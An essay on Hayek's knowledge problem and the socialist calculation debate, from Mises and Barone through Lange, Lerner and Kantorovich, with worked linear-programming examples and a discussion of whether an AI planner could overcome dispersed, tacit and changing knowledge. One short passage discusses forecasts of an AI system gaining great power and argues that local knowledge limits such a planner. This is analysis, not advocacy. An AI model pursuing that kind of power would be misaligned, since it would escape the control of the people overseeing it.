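# Hayek's knowledge problem, Soviet central planning and the limits of superhuman planners

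## The debate over central planning and why it bears on AI

Under central planning, one authority decides what each of many separate workplaces will make and with what materials. The Soviet Union ran its economy this way for about sixty years. Economists have argued for even longer about whether an economy without markets for capital goods (the machines, steel, fuel and buildings used to make other things) can allocate its resources rationally. This dispute, known as the calculation debate, began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920).

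The debate over central planning now also bears on what could make a large plan fail even if it were drawn up by a superhuman planner, meaning an AI that plans much better than any human or human organisation. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the best-known argument that central planners would never have the facts they need, because those facts are scattered among the people who do the work. Other writers blame the failures of central plans on too little computing power, or on misleading reports from the people the planners relied on. Which explanation is right matters for a superhuman planner. More computing power would cure a shortage of calculation, but it is less clear that it would supply a fact nobody has written down or make an evasive factory manager honest.

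### What prices do

In a market economy, nobody draws up an overall plan. The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956), a report on how Soviet factories worked, compared this with the Soviet system. In a market, the purchases of countless consumers, acting through prices, determine what firms produce and which resources they use. The Soviet Union made these decisions through a national plan.

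Prices can do this because they let people respond to events they know nothing about. If oak becomes more expensive than pine, a furniture maker will use more pine, whether the cause is a storm in the forest or a new fashion for oak floors. Prices also let a firm add up costs as different as timber, wages, electricity and rent, and compare the total with what customers pay. If the costs are higher, the firm makes a loss, which, as Mises pointed out, shows that other people know how to make better use of the same materials.

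### Mises's argument of 1920

Mises imagined a state that owns all the means of production and distributes consumer goods in exchange for coupons. People could still trade the goods they received, such as soft drinks for beer, and their trades would set exchange rates between goods such as cigars and cigarettes. They might well still use money for this. But nobody would buy or sell means of production such as blast furnaces, so these would have no prices.

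He granted that the authority might know exactly which goods people need most urgently. It needs no system of accounts to see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, or to decide whether it prefers 1,000 of wine to 500 of oil. The hard part is then choosing among the many ways of producing what it has decided on.

His main example is whether the state should build a new railway, and along which of several routes. The line will make some transport cheaper, but building it will use up labour, iron, coal and machines. In an invented case, one route crosses a valley on a bridge and takes 10,000 extra tonnes of steel, while another goes round the valley and takes 3 million extra hours of digging. With steel at 500 crowns a tonne and labour at 2 crowns an hour, the bridge costs 5 million crowns and the detour 6 million, so the builder chooses the bridge. If steel rises to 700 crowns,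 the bridge costs 7 million and the detour becomes the cheaper route. Without prices, the builder has no common unit for comparing tonnes of steel with hours of digging. An engineer can tell that both routes would work, but can't tell from engineering alone which would require society to give up less, because that depends on what else people could have done with the steel and the labour.

Mises wrote that the socialist state would still make decisions, but it would base them on "vague estimates" and have no way of finding out later whether it had chosen well.

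He considered several solutions. One was to calculate in hours of labour, as Marxists had proposed. Suppose two products each take ten hours in total. The first takes eight hours of direct work plus two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract. The second takes nine hours of direct work plus one unit. Their labour totals are equal, but the first uses twice as much of the material, and the calculation should reflect that if the material is scarce. Hours of labour also differ in skill, and he saw no way to convert one kind into another without first knowing what people would give for the products.

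Another proposed solution was to let state-owned branches of industry trade with one another, so that a sale from the coal syndicate to the iron syndicate, for example, would set a price. Mises replied that a real price could form only if each syndicate owned what it was selling, and that the economy would then no longer be socialist. This argument depends more on definitions than the rest of his case does, and later socialists attacked it directly.

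He conceded that a perfectly unchanging economy could do without calculation, since it could keep repeating whatever the market had last arrived at. But he added that no such economy exists, and that the move to socialism would itself change incomes and therefore demand. He also conceded that state railways or town gasworks inside a market economy can keep sensible accounts, because they buy at market prices and can copy the improvements that private firms make. He thought they would lose this ability only when the market around them had gone.

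Mises allowed that the authority might value a machine by working out what people would lose if it were withdrawn, but his claim that it could not reduce such values to a common unit like money has not held up well. Hayek himself accepted that a single mind with all the data could attach a numerical index of importance to every scarce resource, and would have to do so to plan at all. Mises's difficulty is therefore a problem of calculation if the planner has all the facts and a problem of knowledge if it lacks them, and most of the later debate has been about which of these it is.

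### The later participants

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had partly answered Mises before Mises wrote. In 1908 he showed that a planned economy could be described as a system of equations, though he doubted that anyone could solve them in practice. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange, with Abba Lerner on his side, proposed that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised a way to compute the best use of scarce resources. Hayek answered Lange directly in 1940, and in 1945 he moved the argument from calculation to knowledge.

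Accounts of the dispute differ slightly on what Hayek added. In a February 2025 Econlib piece about an interview with the economist Peter Boettke, David Henderson writes that Mises focused on the lack of incentives under socialism as well as the lack of information, and that Hayek went further by arguing that planners would lack the information even if incentives were not a problem. This describes Hayek's step fairly, but Mises's 1920 essay rests its main case on calculation. It covers incentives separately, in a section on why the managers of public enterprises have too little at stake to take risks or improve anything.

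### The Soviet chain of command

The leaders of the Communist Party set the main goals, and the Council of Ministers, the government proper, issued them as orders. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, was below the Council. Paul Gregory writes in the encyclopedia entry *Bureaucracy, Economic* that Gosplan's main task was to prepare yearly plans for the industrial ministries, which took part in the work. Each ministry ran a branch of industry, such as light industry or tractor building, and divided its plan among its enterprises. An enterprise was usually a factory with a single director, who was responsible for the results.

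A factory could not simply buy steel. Gosplan divided the most important materials among the ministries, and a supply agency, Gossnab, worked out the details and ran the warehouses the ministries drew from. Gossnab took on much of this role only with the 1965 reforms. Before then, the ministries' own supply organisations did most of the rationing. Even in the late 1970s, according to Gregory, only half of the rationed goods by value went through Gossnab.

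In the encyclopedia entry *Enterprise, Soviet*, Susan Linz describes the plan as enterprises received it. A furniture factory, for example, was told how many tables and how many chairs to make and was allocated materials. The state bank transferred money between the accounts of customers and suppliers to match deliveries. Soviet steel and machinery therefore had prices, but central offices set them from average costs, left out any charge for capital, and did not adjust them when a good became scarce. These prices served for bookkeeping but could not guide the kind of choice Mises had in mind.

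The output target guided the director's decisions. Meeting it earned a large cash bonus, while a factory that failed to make a profit usually received a subsidy. The planners preferred "taut" plans, which set high targets for the materials and capacity available. Officials at every level above the factory faced the same pressure. The CIA analysts noted that each ministry and each directorate within it had its own plan, and that superiors judged each official by whether the unit fulfilled it. Everyone therefore had reason to seek an easy target and a generous supply of materials.

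The planners who sent orders down this chain depended on figures sent up it. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) examines the once-secret files of the 1930s and finds that planning consisted largely of exchanging information and bargaining over it. The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, dealt mostly in very broad totals, such as the gross output of heavy industry, and left specialists to work out the rest with the ministries.

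### Computation, knowledge and incentives

Suppose a tractor factory has stopped because it has run out of one size of bearing, and it needs 200 to start again. Other sites in the country have enough of them, and the planners want to find them. They can fail for three different reasons.

Suppose first that the planners have a complete and accurate file of every stock, every machine and every possible use for a bearing. They still have to decide whose bearings to take. If they take them from a harvester factory, it will run short and need replacements from somewhere else, and so on through thousands of connected plants. By the time the office has worked out the best answer, the month is over. The difficulty of working out the best plan once the planner has all the relevant facts is called the computation problem, and a faster computer is the right remedy for it.

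Unlimited computing power would let planners work through their information faster, but it would not supply the facts missing from it. Suppose a storekeeper in a repair shop 300 kilometres away has a crate of bearings left over from a scrapped machine. They are nominally the wrong size, but the storekeeper knows from handling them that they would fit after an hour's grinding. The storekeeper has never had a reason to tell anyone this, and might struggle to explain the judgement if asked. Next week the crate goes for scrap. Nobody has lied or been lazy, but no form, however well designed, had a line for this. Hayek had such cases in mind when he listed, among the things worth knowing, "a surplus stock which can be drawn upon during an interruption of supplies". Economists call what the storekeeper knows local knowledge, and the part that is hard to put into words tacit knowledge. The knowledge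 problem is Hayek's claim that no one mind ever has all the relevant facts, because they are dispersed, often unspoken and quick to change, and because people's own choices partly create them.

In the third case, a neighbouring factory has 500 bearings of the right size on a shelf, counted and labelled, but its director reports that there are none. The director's bonus depends on next month's target, and because deliveries are unreliable, a private reserve is the best insurance available. Linz describes managers habitually ordering more materials than they needed and understating what their plants could produce. This is the incentive problem, the difficulty of getting people who hold information to report it truthfully and act on orders. The number of bearings would be easy to report, but the director has a reason to hide it. An inspector, a sensor on the shelf, or a bonus that did not punish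 candour would help.

The second and third cases look the same to the planners, since both reach them as a report that there are no suitable bearings. This makes the Soviet record hard to interpret, because a shortage reported in the archives does not by itself show whether someone hid the goods or nobody knew they would work.

### How the argument reached AI

By 2023, economists had begun to reconsider Hayek's argument. Acemoglu (2023) wrote that artificial intelligence may have changed the debate even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modelled this idea formally in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They distinguish two effects of AI. It can turn local knowledge into records that others can copy, which they call codification, and it can increase the amount of information one decision-maker can process. The first effect bears on the knowledge problem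 and the second on the computation problem. They expect both to favour central control.

Others think Hayek's argument also applies to AI. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a statement in which the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek's view that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because of the kind of knowledge that production needs. The company said a centralised AI would face the same challenge. The economics blogger DBx (2026) shared the statement, commenting that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That comparison is much too quick, because an AI, unlike an abacus, could read a million delivery notes or listen in on a repair shop, and the dispute is about whether doing so would be enough.

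Hayek's argument also applies to forecasts in which an AI system gains great power. These forecasts often assume that a system that plans better than everyone else will also achieve its goals. By Hayek's reasoning, even an excellent plan can fail in execution, because the planner may lack local knowledge. A superhuman planner might design an excellent factory without knowing that the access road floods every April, which a local haulier would know.

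Mises's remark about town gasworks suggests one limit to the comparison with the Soviet Union. Gosplan had to replace a market, but an AI pursuing a single goal inside a market economy could buy steel and judge from the price how scarce it is, so Mises's own argument hardly applies to it. Hayek's argument and the incentive problem might still apply wherever the plan depends on what particular people know and on whether they cooperate. How much of the Soviet experience carries over therefore depends on what went wrong there. The explanation most favorable to an AI planner is that the Soviet planners could not calculate fast enough.

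## The view that planners lacked computing power

On this view, running an economy means solving a very large set of equations, which Soviet planners could not do because they worked mostly by hand. Markets solve them, but slowly and with a good deal of error, so a fast enough computer could do better than either. The essay *Capitalism as socialism* traces the idea to the economists Vilfredo Pareto, Enrico Barone and Fred Taylor, none of whom argued from a socialist point of view.

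### Barone's equations

In *The Ministry of Production* (1908), Barone imagined a ministry that has taken over a country's land and capital and wants to make its people as well off as possible. There is no money. For its accounts, the ministry keeps a list of ratios, which Barone called equivalents, at which goods and services exchange. People bring the products of their work to state shops, take other goods at these ratios, and decide what to consume and how much to save.

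The ministry starts with almost any feasible set of equivalents and improves it step by step. Suppose a lamp has an equivalent of 12, and the labour, materials and machine time that go into it have equivalents adding up to 9. Making another lamp turns inputs worth 9 into a product worth 12, so the ministry makes more lamps until the two figures are equal. Almost any change will hurt somebody, so Barone required only that the winners gain more than the losers lose.

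He showed that this procedure yields as many equations as unknowns, and that they are the same equations that describe free competition. The ministry would therefore have to bring back prices, wages, rent and interest, perhaps under other names. To find the right rate of interest, for example, it would announce a premium for people who postponed their consumption and see how much they saved. It would then check whether the machines it could build with those savings would produce enough to pay the premium. If not, it would try a lower premium.

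Barone also worked out what would happen if the state let its factories use land and machinery free of charge. Setting these charges to zero adds equations to a system that already has as many as it can satisfy, so the ministry has to give up some of the conditions for producing at the lowest cost. In practice, people waste what is free. Soviet prices left out any charge for capital, so at least this part of the Soviet Union's trouble came from policy, and faster computation would not have fixed it.

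Barone's doubts about solving the equations were narrower than later writers often suggest. He thought that if the ministry accepted existing production techniques as fixed, a vast organisation could collect everyone's wants and find the equivalents on paper. This would take "gigantic" labour but only simple mathematics. But he found it "frankly inconceivable" that the ministry could work out on paper which techniques were cheapest. It would have to build a larger foundry to learn whether one would cut costs, and some of these experiments would fail, just as firms fail under competition.

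### Lange's trial and error

By the 1930s the argument had shifted to the number of equations planners would have to solve. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins, as Lange summarized them, held that nobody could in practice solve a system of thousands of equations or more. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Lange replied that nobody needed to solve them on paper, because a socialist economy could find the answer by trial and error, as a market does.

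In Lange's model, people choose their own jobs and buy what they like, so *Capitalism as socialism* describes it as having genuine markets for labour and consumer goods. The state owns the capital goods, such as steel and machinery, and there is no market for them. Instead, a Central Planning Board posts their prices, which every manager must treat as fixed.

The managers follow two rules instead of aiming for profit. Lerner (1936) restated these rules in *A Note on Socialist Economics* to criticise them. Under the first, each manager should produce at the lowest possible average cost by choosing the cheapest mix of inputs and the scale of output that minimises that cost. A brickworks that can burn either coal or gas burns whichever has the lower posted price. Under the second, each industry should produce the amount at which the price of its product equals this lowest average cost. Lerner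 noted that the second rule did not seem to be addressed to anybody in particular, though it might describe the job of an official in charge of the whole industry.

The board then looks for shortages and surpluses. Suppose it prices coal at 10 roubles a tonne, and factories and households ask for 120,000 tonnes a month while the mines offer only 100,000. The board raises the price to 12. Some users switch to other fuels and the mines open more expensive seams, so the mines offer 120,000 tonnes while users want only 100,000. The board tries 11, and supply and demand are both 110,000 tonnes. It does the same for every other good, and repeats the process whenever changing one price causes a shortage or surplus of another good. Lange added, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, that a real board would start from the prices it inherited and keep making small adjustments.

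The best feature of this scheme is that the board needs little information. To price coal, it needs to know only whether coal is piling up or running out, and it needs no description of any mine or power station. Trial and error would supply the prices for capital goods that Mises thought impossible. However, an actual board might not change prices often enough. Langbert, a critic of Lange, argues that political and bureaucratic processes are too inflexible for trial and error, and that this inflexibility caused socialist planning to fail.

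### What Lerner added

Lerner agreed with Lange's aim but thought Lange had copied the wrong feature of competition. Under perfect competition, a good's price equals both its average cost and its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Lange's rule used average cost. Lerner argued that only marginal cost matters for using resources well, because it measures what society gives up to make the next unit.

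The difference matters wherever there is spare capacity. Suppose a ferry costs 1,000 roubles a day to run, each passenger adds 1 rouble to that, and 500 people travel. The average cost is 3 roubles. At a fare of 3, someone willing to pay 2 stays ashore, even though the ferry has an empty seat and carrying them would cost only 1. Lerner would set the fare at 1 rouble. He accepted that an enterprise following his rule might run at a loss, which for this ferry would be 1,000 roubles a day.

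That result creates a difficulty his note does not discuss. Under Lerner's rule even a well-run ferry loses money, so a loss is no longer a sign of waste, as it was for Mises. The board needs another way to tell a well-run ferry from a badly run one.

Lerner also pointed out that Lange's two rules can conflict. If a country needs only two or three large steelworks, the output at which they are cheapest to run would match the output people want at that price only by luck.

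Lerner also corrected Lange on a smaller point. The state earns income from the capital it owns and pays it out to the people as a social dividend, which Lange wanted to make proportional to wages. Lerner imagined one job that pays £2 a week and a less pleasant one that pays £3, with a dividend that doubles both. Total incomes are then £4 and £6, so people will keep taking the unpleasant job until the extra £2 only just makes up for its unpleasantness. Since they produce only £1 more there, too many people take it. The dividend therefore has to be independent of the wage. Lange revised his essay for the book version of 1938, and according to *Capitalism as socialism*, Lerner's criticisms led to important changes.

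### The market as an old computer

Kowalik (1987) reports in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange received Hayek's sharp reply in the summer of 1940 and promised to answer it in the autumn, but never did. In 1945 a publisher asked Lange for a second edition of the 1938 book. He first agreed, then wrote that his views had moved too far from it for a revision to work. Kowalik thinks the most likely reason is that Lange had come to favour a mixed economy with a full market.

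Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that if he were rewriting his old article, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market "one of the oldest historical devices for solving simultaneous equations". It works like a thermostat, which measures the gap between the actual and desired temperatures and acts to close it. In a market, the gap is a shortage or surplus, and a change in price closes it.

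On this view, the market is a poor computing device because its adjustments come late and often overshoot. In a cobweb cycle, for example, a high price for pigs leads farmers to breed too many, the price collapses, farmers breed too few, and the price climbs again. Lange admitted that his 1936 article had simply assumed that prices set by trial and error would settle down. A computer can make its errors during the calculation, before anyone acts on the prices. Every price change in a real market also makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist it.

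Lange still saw a place for the market, because he thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer or would need one too expensive to build. The socialist countries already sold consumer goods through markets, and he thought a computer's forecasts of demand would have to be confirmed by what people bought. But he did not trust the market with long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. For example, nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. The planner needs to know how scarce things will be once the plan is under way, and Lange proposed to compute this from the plan.

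The essay is the most confident statement of the computing view by a major economist, but it answers only the claim about the number of equations. It does not mention Hayek's 1945 argument about where the facts in the equations would come from. Its claim that a computer could solve the equations in under a second was also far too optimistic for 1960s machines if it referred to a whole economy in detail.

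### Kantorovich and the plywood trust

The method Lange had in mind for long-term plans began in 1938, when engineers from a Soviet plywood trust asked Kantorovich, then a young professor in Leningrad, for advice. The trust had several machines for peeling logs into thin sheets, and some were better suited than others to particular kinds of wood. The engineers wanted to know which wood to send to which machine.

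An invented example shows why this is harder than it looks. Machine A peels ten logs an hour, whether birch or pine. Machine B peels eight birch logs an hour but only four pine logs. The trust needs equal numbers of each. If each machine peels equal numbers of both, A produces five of each an hour and B about 2.7, for a total of 7.7 of each. But if B peels only birch, and A spends 54 minutes of every hour on pine and six on birch, the trust gets nine of each. Output rises by 17 per cent with the same machines and the same wood. Machine B should peel no pine because in the time it takes to peel one pine log it could peel two birch logs, while machine A could peel only one.

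A supervisor with two machines could find the best arrangement by trying a few, but with many machines and many kinds of wood there are far too many to try. In 1939, Kantorovich published a method for calculating the best one. It became known as linear programming and applies whenever both the goal and the limits are linear, so that doubling every activity doubles both the result and the resources used. Others later reinvented it in the West.

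### A worked example

Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 hours of skilled labour. A tractor takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 hour. A plough takes 1 tonne and 1 hour. The planner values a tractor at 3 and a plough at 2. If T is the number of tractors and P the number of ploughs, the problem is to make 3T + 2P as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

- steel: 2T + P ≤ 100
- labour: T + P ≤ 80

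Neither number can be negative. If a linear problem has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner, where enough of the limits meet to fix both numbers. This problem has three corners besides the plan to make nothing.

| Tractors | Ploughs | Steel used | Labour used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 180 |

The best plan is 20 tractors and 60 ploughs, worth 180. Making only tractors wastes labour, and making only ploughs wastes steel.

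Suppose there is one more tonne of steel. The best plan becomes 21 tractors and 59 ploughs, which uses 101 tonnes and 80 hours and is worth 63 + 118 = 181. The extra tonne adds 1 to the value, so steel has a shadow price of 1. A resource's shadow price is the amount by which the best attainable value rises when there is one more unit of that resource. With one more hour of labour instead, the best plan is 19 tractors and 62 ploughs, worth 57 + 124 = 181, so labour also has a shadow price of 1.

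The planner can also find these prices directly. If s is the price of steel and l the price of labour, the resources in each product should cost exactly what the product is worth:

- tractor: 2s + l = 3
- plough: s + l = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = 1, and so l = 1. At these prices the available steel and labour are worth 100 + 80 = 180, the same as the best plan. This also proves that no better plan exists, because the value of any plan, 3T + 2P, equals the steel it uses, 2T + P, which can't exceed 100, plus the labour it uses, T + P, which can't exceed 80.

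Steel has a useful price in this example even though nobody has bought or sold any. Suppose an engineer proposes to make each plough from half a tonne of steel and 1.4 hours of work. This saves steel but takes more labour, the same kind of choice as in Mises's railway example. At the shadow prices, the new method costs 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 per plough, against 2 for the old one, so it is worth adopting. The engineer can see this from the two prices alone, without knowing anything about tractors.

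The prices also change when scarcity changes. If only 70 tonnes of steel were available, the best plan would be 70 ploughs and no tractors. Ten hours of labour would go unused, so an extra hour would be worth nothing and an extra tonne of steel would be worth 2. Soviet prices did not respond to scarcity in this way.

The planner has to send the factory a quantity as well as prices. At prices of 1 and 1, a manager breaks even on any number of tractors, so the manager can tell from the prices which methods are worth using, but not that the factory should stop at 20 tractors.

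Feiwel (1978) explains why prices of this kind need no market. A price is ordinarily what people pay in an exchange, but the word can also mean the terms on which one alternative is available in place of another. Planning requires only the second kind of price, and anyone who knows what is wanted and how inputs turn into products can work it out. Kantorovich's method does this, and it is the computing view's best answer to Mises.

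### What the calculation takes as given

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, writes the general problem as choosing a plan y that makes v · y as large as possible while keeping Cy ≤ x. In the tractor example, v holds the values 3 and 2, C is the table of how much steel and labour each product takes, and x holds the 100 tonnes of steel and 80 hours of labour. A national plan has the same form with vastly more rows and columns. Someone has to supply v, C and x before the computer can find y and the shadow prices.

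Shalizi discussed each of these inputs in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning. The method needs a quantity to maximise, complete and accurate knowledge of the available resources and of what the economy can make from them, a linear problem, and an immense amount of computing time. More powerful computers supply the computing time and help with some nonlinear problems, but they don't supply the quantity to maximise or the knowledge of resources and production.

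The values in v express trade-offs, such as how many towels people would give up for one more nappy. In the tractor example, they determine the best plan. If the planner valued a tractor at 5 instead of 3, the best plan would be 50 tractors and no ploughs, and spare labour would be worth nothing. A private firm can aim to maximise profit because it can look up what its products sell for. A planner in charge of the whole economy sets the prices of consumer goods, so a plan that maximises profit at those prices only reflects the planner's own choices.

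Shalizi notes that Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in which goods should be made, as in the plywood example, and then maximising the number of complete sets. But someone still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on broad totals, but officials would then have to fill in millions of details, each of which is also a choice about what people should have. Lange's model does better here because consumers choose what to buy. The difficulty is also much smaller for a planner with a single clear goal, such as building as many power stations as possible by a set date.

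The figures the computer uses have to be true. Suppose the factory in the example has 100 tonnes of steel but its director reports 80. Even with correct arithmetic, the computer will order 80 ploughs and no tractors, a plan worth 160. If reports err at random, planners can use methods that do well on average, but Shalizi writes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie. Broad categories also cause errors, because the plan works only if everything under one heading can replace everything else under it. Kantorovich complained that the economist Wassily Leontief's tables, which lumped whole industries together, were too crude for planning.

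The table C leaves out some ordinary features of production, such as fixed costs. An aeroplane from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, so the first passenger costs far more than the hundredth. Fixed costs violate the assumption that everything scales in proportion, and no known method handles them efficiently in general. They also cause problems for markets, where they tend to produce monopolies, so they do not clearly favour either system.

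The table must also contain every technique worth considering, so Barone's objection applies here too. Planners can include the engineer's method for making ploughs only after somebody has thought of it and found that it takes 1.4 hours rather than 2. Engineers can now simulate some of the trials that Barone thought a ministry would have to run at full size, and better simulation would weaken his objection further. But simulating a foundry also requires measurements from real ones, including how the ore behaves in the furnace and how long the crew takes to clear a blockage.

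## The view that the knowledge cannot be gathered in one place

Hayek's objection to central planning is about the facts that a planning calculation takes as given. He first made the argument in the 1930s and was still defending it in the 1980s.

### Who has the data?

Economists call the facts a calculation starts from "data", which is Latin for "things given". Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, asked to whom they are given. When one person makes a plan, the data are whatever that person believes, true or false, but when an economist writes equations for a whole society, they are the true facts, which the economist assumes. Hayek thought economists confused the two meanings, and so took for granted that people already knew things they would have to find out.

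Hayek used house-building as an example. Suppose brickmakers have made bricks for 1,000 houses, plumbers have prepared pipes for 1,000, and families have saved enough to buy 1,000. Everyone can carry out their plans unless something unexpected happens, such as a flood. If the plumbers have prepared for only 700, some plans will fail even if nothing unexpected happens. Hayek wanted to know how such plans come to match when each person knows so little about the others. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour.

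Hayek believed that people's expectations tend to become more accurate, but wrote that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when and how. He also saw that people's plans can fit together even when they don't know something valuable. Suppose a brickworks buys coal while the sawmill next door pays a carter to take away its sawdust. Both firms can carry on for years without learning that the sawdust would burn in the kiln. Hayek wrote that further conditions would have to hold for a market to do as well as an "omniscient dictator". One might be that, for each possible use of a resource, at least some of its owners know about that use. The essay therefore doesn't show that markets find the best use of every resource.

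Hayek returned to the word "data" in *Two Pages of Fiction* (1982), a reply to Lange. Lange had asserted that socialist administrators would know as much about methods of production as capitalist entrepreneurs do. Hayek complained that Lange gave no reason to believe this. A thousand foremen may together know how to run a thousand workshops, but that does not mean the planning office knows what they know. *On Hayek's confutation of market socialism* likewise treats the analysis of "data" as the core of Hayek's case.

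The complaint is a stronger objection to a plan computed from one central table than to Lange's trial and error, which leaves knowledge of production with the managers. Hayek made a better argument against trial and error in his 1940 reply. A board can post a price for coal, but firms build most ships and much heavy machinery to order, so there is no standard product to price. In a market, rival bidders work out what each job should cost.

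### The tin example

Hayek explained in 1945 how people can act on facts they do not have. He supposed that tin has become scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone, and stressed that it does not matter which. With some invented details, the process goes like this:

1. A mine floods. The few firms that relied on it look for tin elsewhere and bid the price up from 100 to 120.
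2. A cannery that has never heard of the mine sees the new price. Glass jars become cheaper than tins once tin costs more than 110, so it switches to glass.
3. The cannery's orders push up the price of glass, and a dairy replaces some of its bottles with waxed cartons.
4. A scrap dealer finds it worthwhile to melt down old pewter, and a poorer mine in another country reopens a seam.
5. These savings and new supplies make up for the lost output, and the price settles at 112.

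A solder maker who would pay 200 for tin keeps buying it, as a well-informed planner would also want. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though hardly any of them know about the flood. Hayek explained that their "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap" for the news to reach everyone in the form of a price. A planner would need to know about the jars, the cartons and the pewter to give the same orders directly. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all this information could reach the same result.

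Hayek's claim that the cause of a price rise does not matter holds better for day-to-day purchases than for investments. A cannery deciding whether to scrap its tinning machines wants to know why the price of tin rose. Scrapping them would be an expensive mistake if the cause is a flooded mine that will reopen in a fortnight, but it may be wise if a new industry will need tin for decades. Futures markets help, but the people who trade in them have to study the causes.

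The knowledge problem combines four claims about facts like these. They are scattered, they are often unspoken, they change quickly, and people's own choices partly create them. Better technology would affect each claim differently, though writers often treat the four as one.

### Scattered knowledge

Hayek described knowledge as scattered among people such as the shipper who fills half-empty cargo steamers and the estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. He thought such knowledge could not reach a planner because it would have to be sent as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. A planner would not learn from a report of 500 pumps that one leaks and another stands beside a railway siding. He concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

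This part of the argument is weaker now than it was in 1945, when planners worked with totals because clerks could not handle much else. A computer can keep a separate record for every pump. Better sensors and communication links would remove the difficulty completely only if some person or instrument noticed each useful fact and recorded it in enough detail, and the planner recognised when it mattered.

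Recognising what matters may be the hardest of these. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli imagines a planner who wants to find the best car for a woman called Sarah. The planner can easily look up her bank balance, but would find it harder to learn that her uncle repairs cars nearby and would charge her less than his other customers. That fact could be recorded in one sentence, but only if someone thought to write it down.

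The economist Israel Kirzner argued in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984) that people can plan a search only for something they know they lack. He considers someone who needs to speak to a person called Z and sets out to find Z's telephone number. Even a well-planned search may waste time, because the searcher may not know that Z is in the same room, that the number is on a list beside the telephone, or that Z is the wrong person to ask. Kirzner thought a central planner would have the same problem on the scale of a whole society.

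Cheap storage weakens the argument somewhat, because a planner that records everything does not have to decide in advance what to look for. It still has to find the useful connections in the records, which depends partly on computing power. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had attended Hayek's classes in London, raised a different objection in a comment published with Kirzner's paper. Firms and individuals also act on incomplete information, and there are well-developed theories of how to search and decide sensibly under uncertainty. Ignorance alone is therefore not an argument for the market. Kirzner also needs the claim that many independent people will stumble on more of the missing facts than one planner would. That is plausible, but it depends on how the planner searches.

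### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and a formula from physics describes how sharply. Most cyclists have never heard of the formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

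Hayek's 1945 essay relies little on this idea. It is more prominent in his *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a lecture he gave in 1968. There he wrote that a person's particular mix of skills is mostly not something they could list in detail or report to a government agency, and that much of it is an ability to spot certain conditions. He later added, in a passage that Kirzner quotes, that people discover what they know only when they face a problem it would help to solve. Don Lavoie, who acknowledged a large debt to Polanyi, made this idea central to his case against planning. In *National Economic Planning* (1985), he argued that gathering more information would not be enough, because the knowledge planners need is inarticulate and tied to its context.

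Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell is mainly an argument against gathering knowledge by questionnaire. Sensors can still record a welder who cannot explain how to make a good joint. A machine could learn the skill from those recordings if they captured enough of what the welder sees and does. How often this is possible is an empirical question, and the answer has changed as AI has improved. Skills used only in rare emergencies would be harder to capture, because there would be few examples to record.

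A planner also doesn't need to have every skill it uses. A shipyard manager who can't weld can still employ good welders, as long as the manager can tell who is good. Tacit knowledge limits central planning most when a decision at the centre depends on judgements that only people elsewhere can make, such as whether a weld will survive the winter.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". He thought planners underestimated change because they looked at totals, which are far steadier than the details behind them. Bread deliveries to a city may hardly vary from month to month, but only because one baker steps in when another's oven breaks. Even a highly mechanised factory depends on getting roof tiles or stationery at short notice.

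Faster technology affects this claim more directly than the others. Suppose a lorry will leave a depot half empty at four o'clock. A monthly report would arrive too late to help fill it, but an office that learns of the space at three o'clock and finds a load by half past three can use it. In general, planners must observe a fact, send it, work out a response and deliver the order before the fact stops being useful. Planners in the 1940s could rarely do this. Today it is often easy for a lorry, though the calculation takes longer if each change forces the planner to revise a large part of the plan.

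Who should make a decision depends on where the relevant facts are, as well as on how fast they can be sent. A crane operator who sees a cable fray should stop the crane, even if a message to headquarters takes only a tenth of a second, because headquarters has no relevant facts to add. Faster links help most when a good decision needs facts from several places.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

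In the 1968 lecture, Hayek compared competition to a sporting event or a prize for poems, which would be absurd to hold if everyone knew beforehand who would win. He thought that people likewise use market competition to discover what they don't yet know, including which things are goods and how scarce they are. Before anyone sells a new kind of bicycle, there may be no record of how many people want it, and the people themselves may not know.

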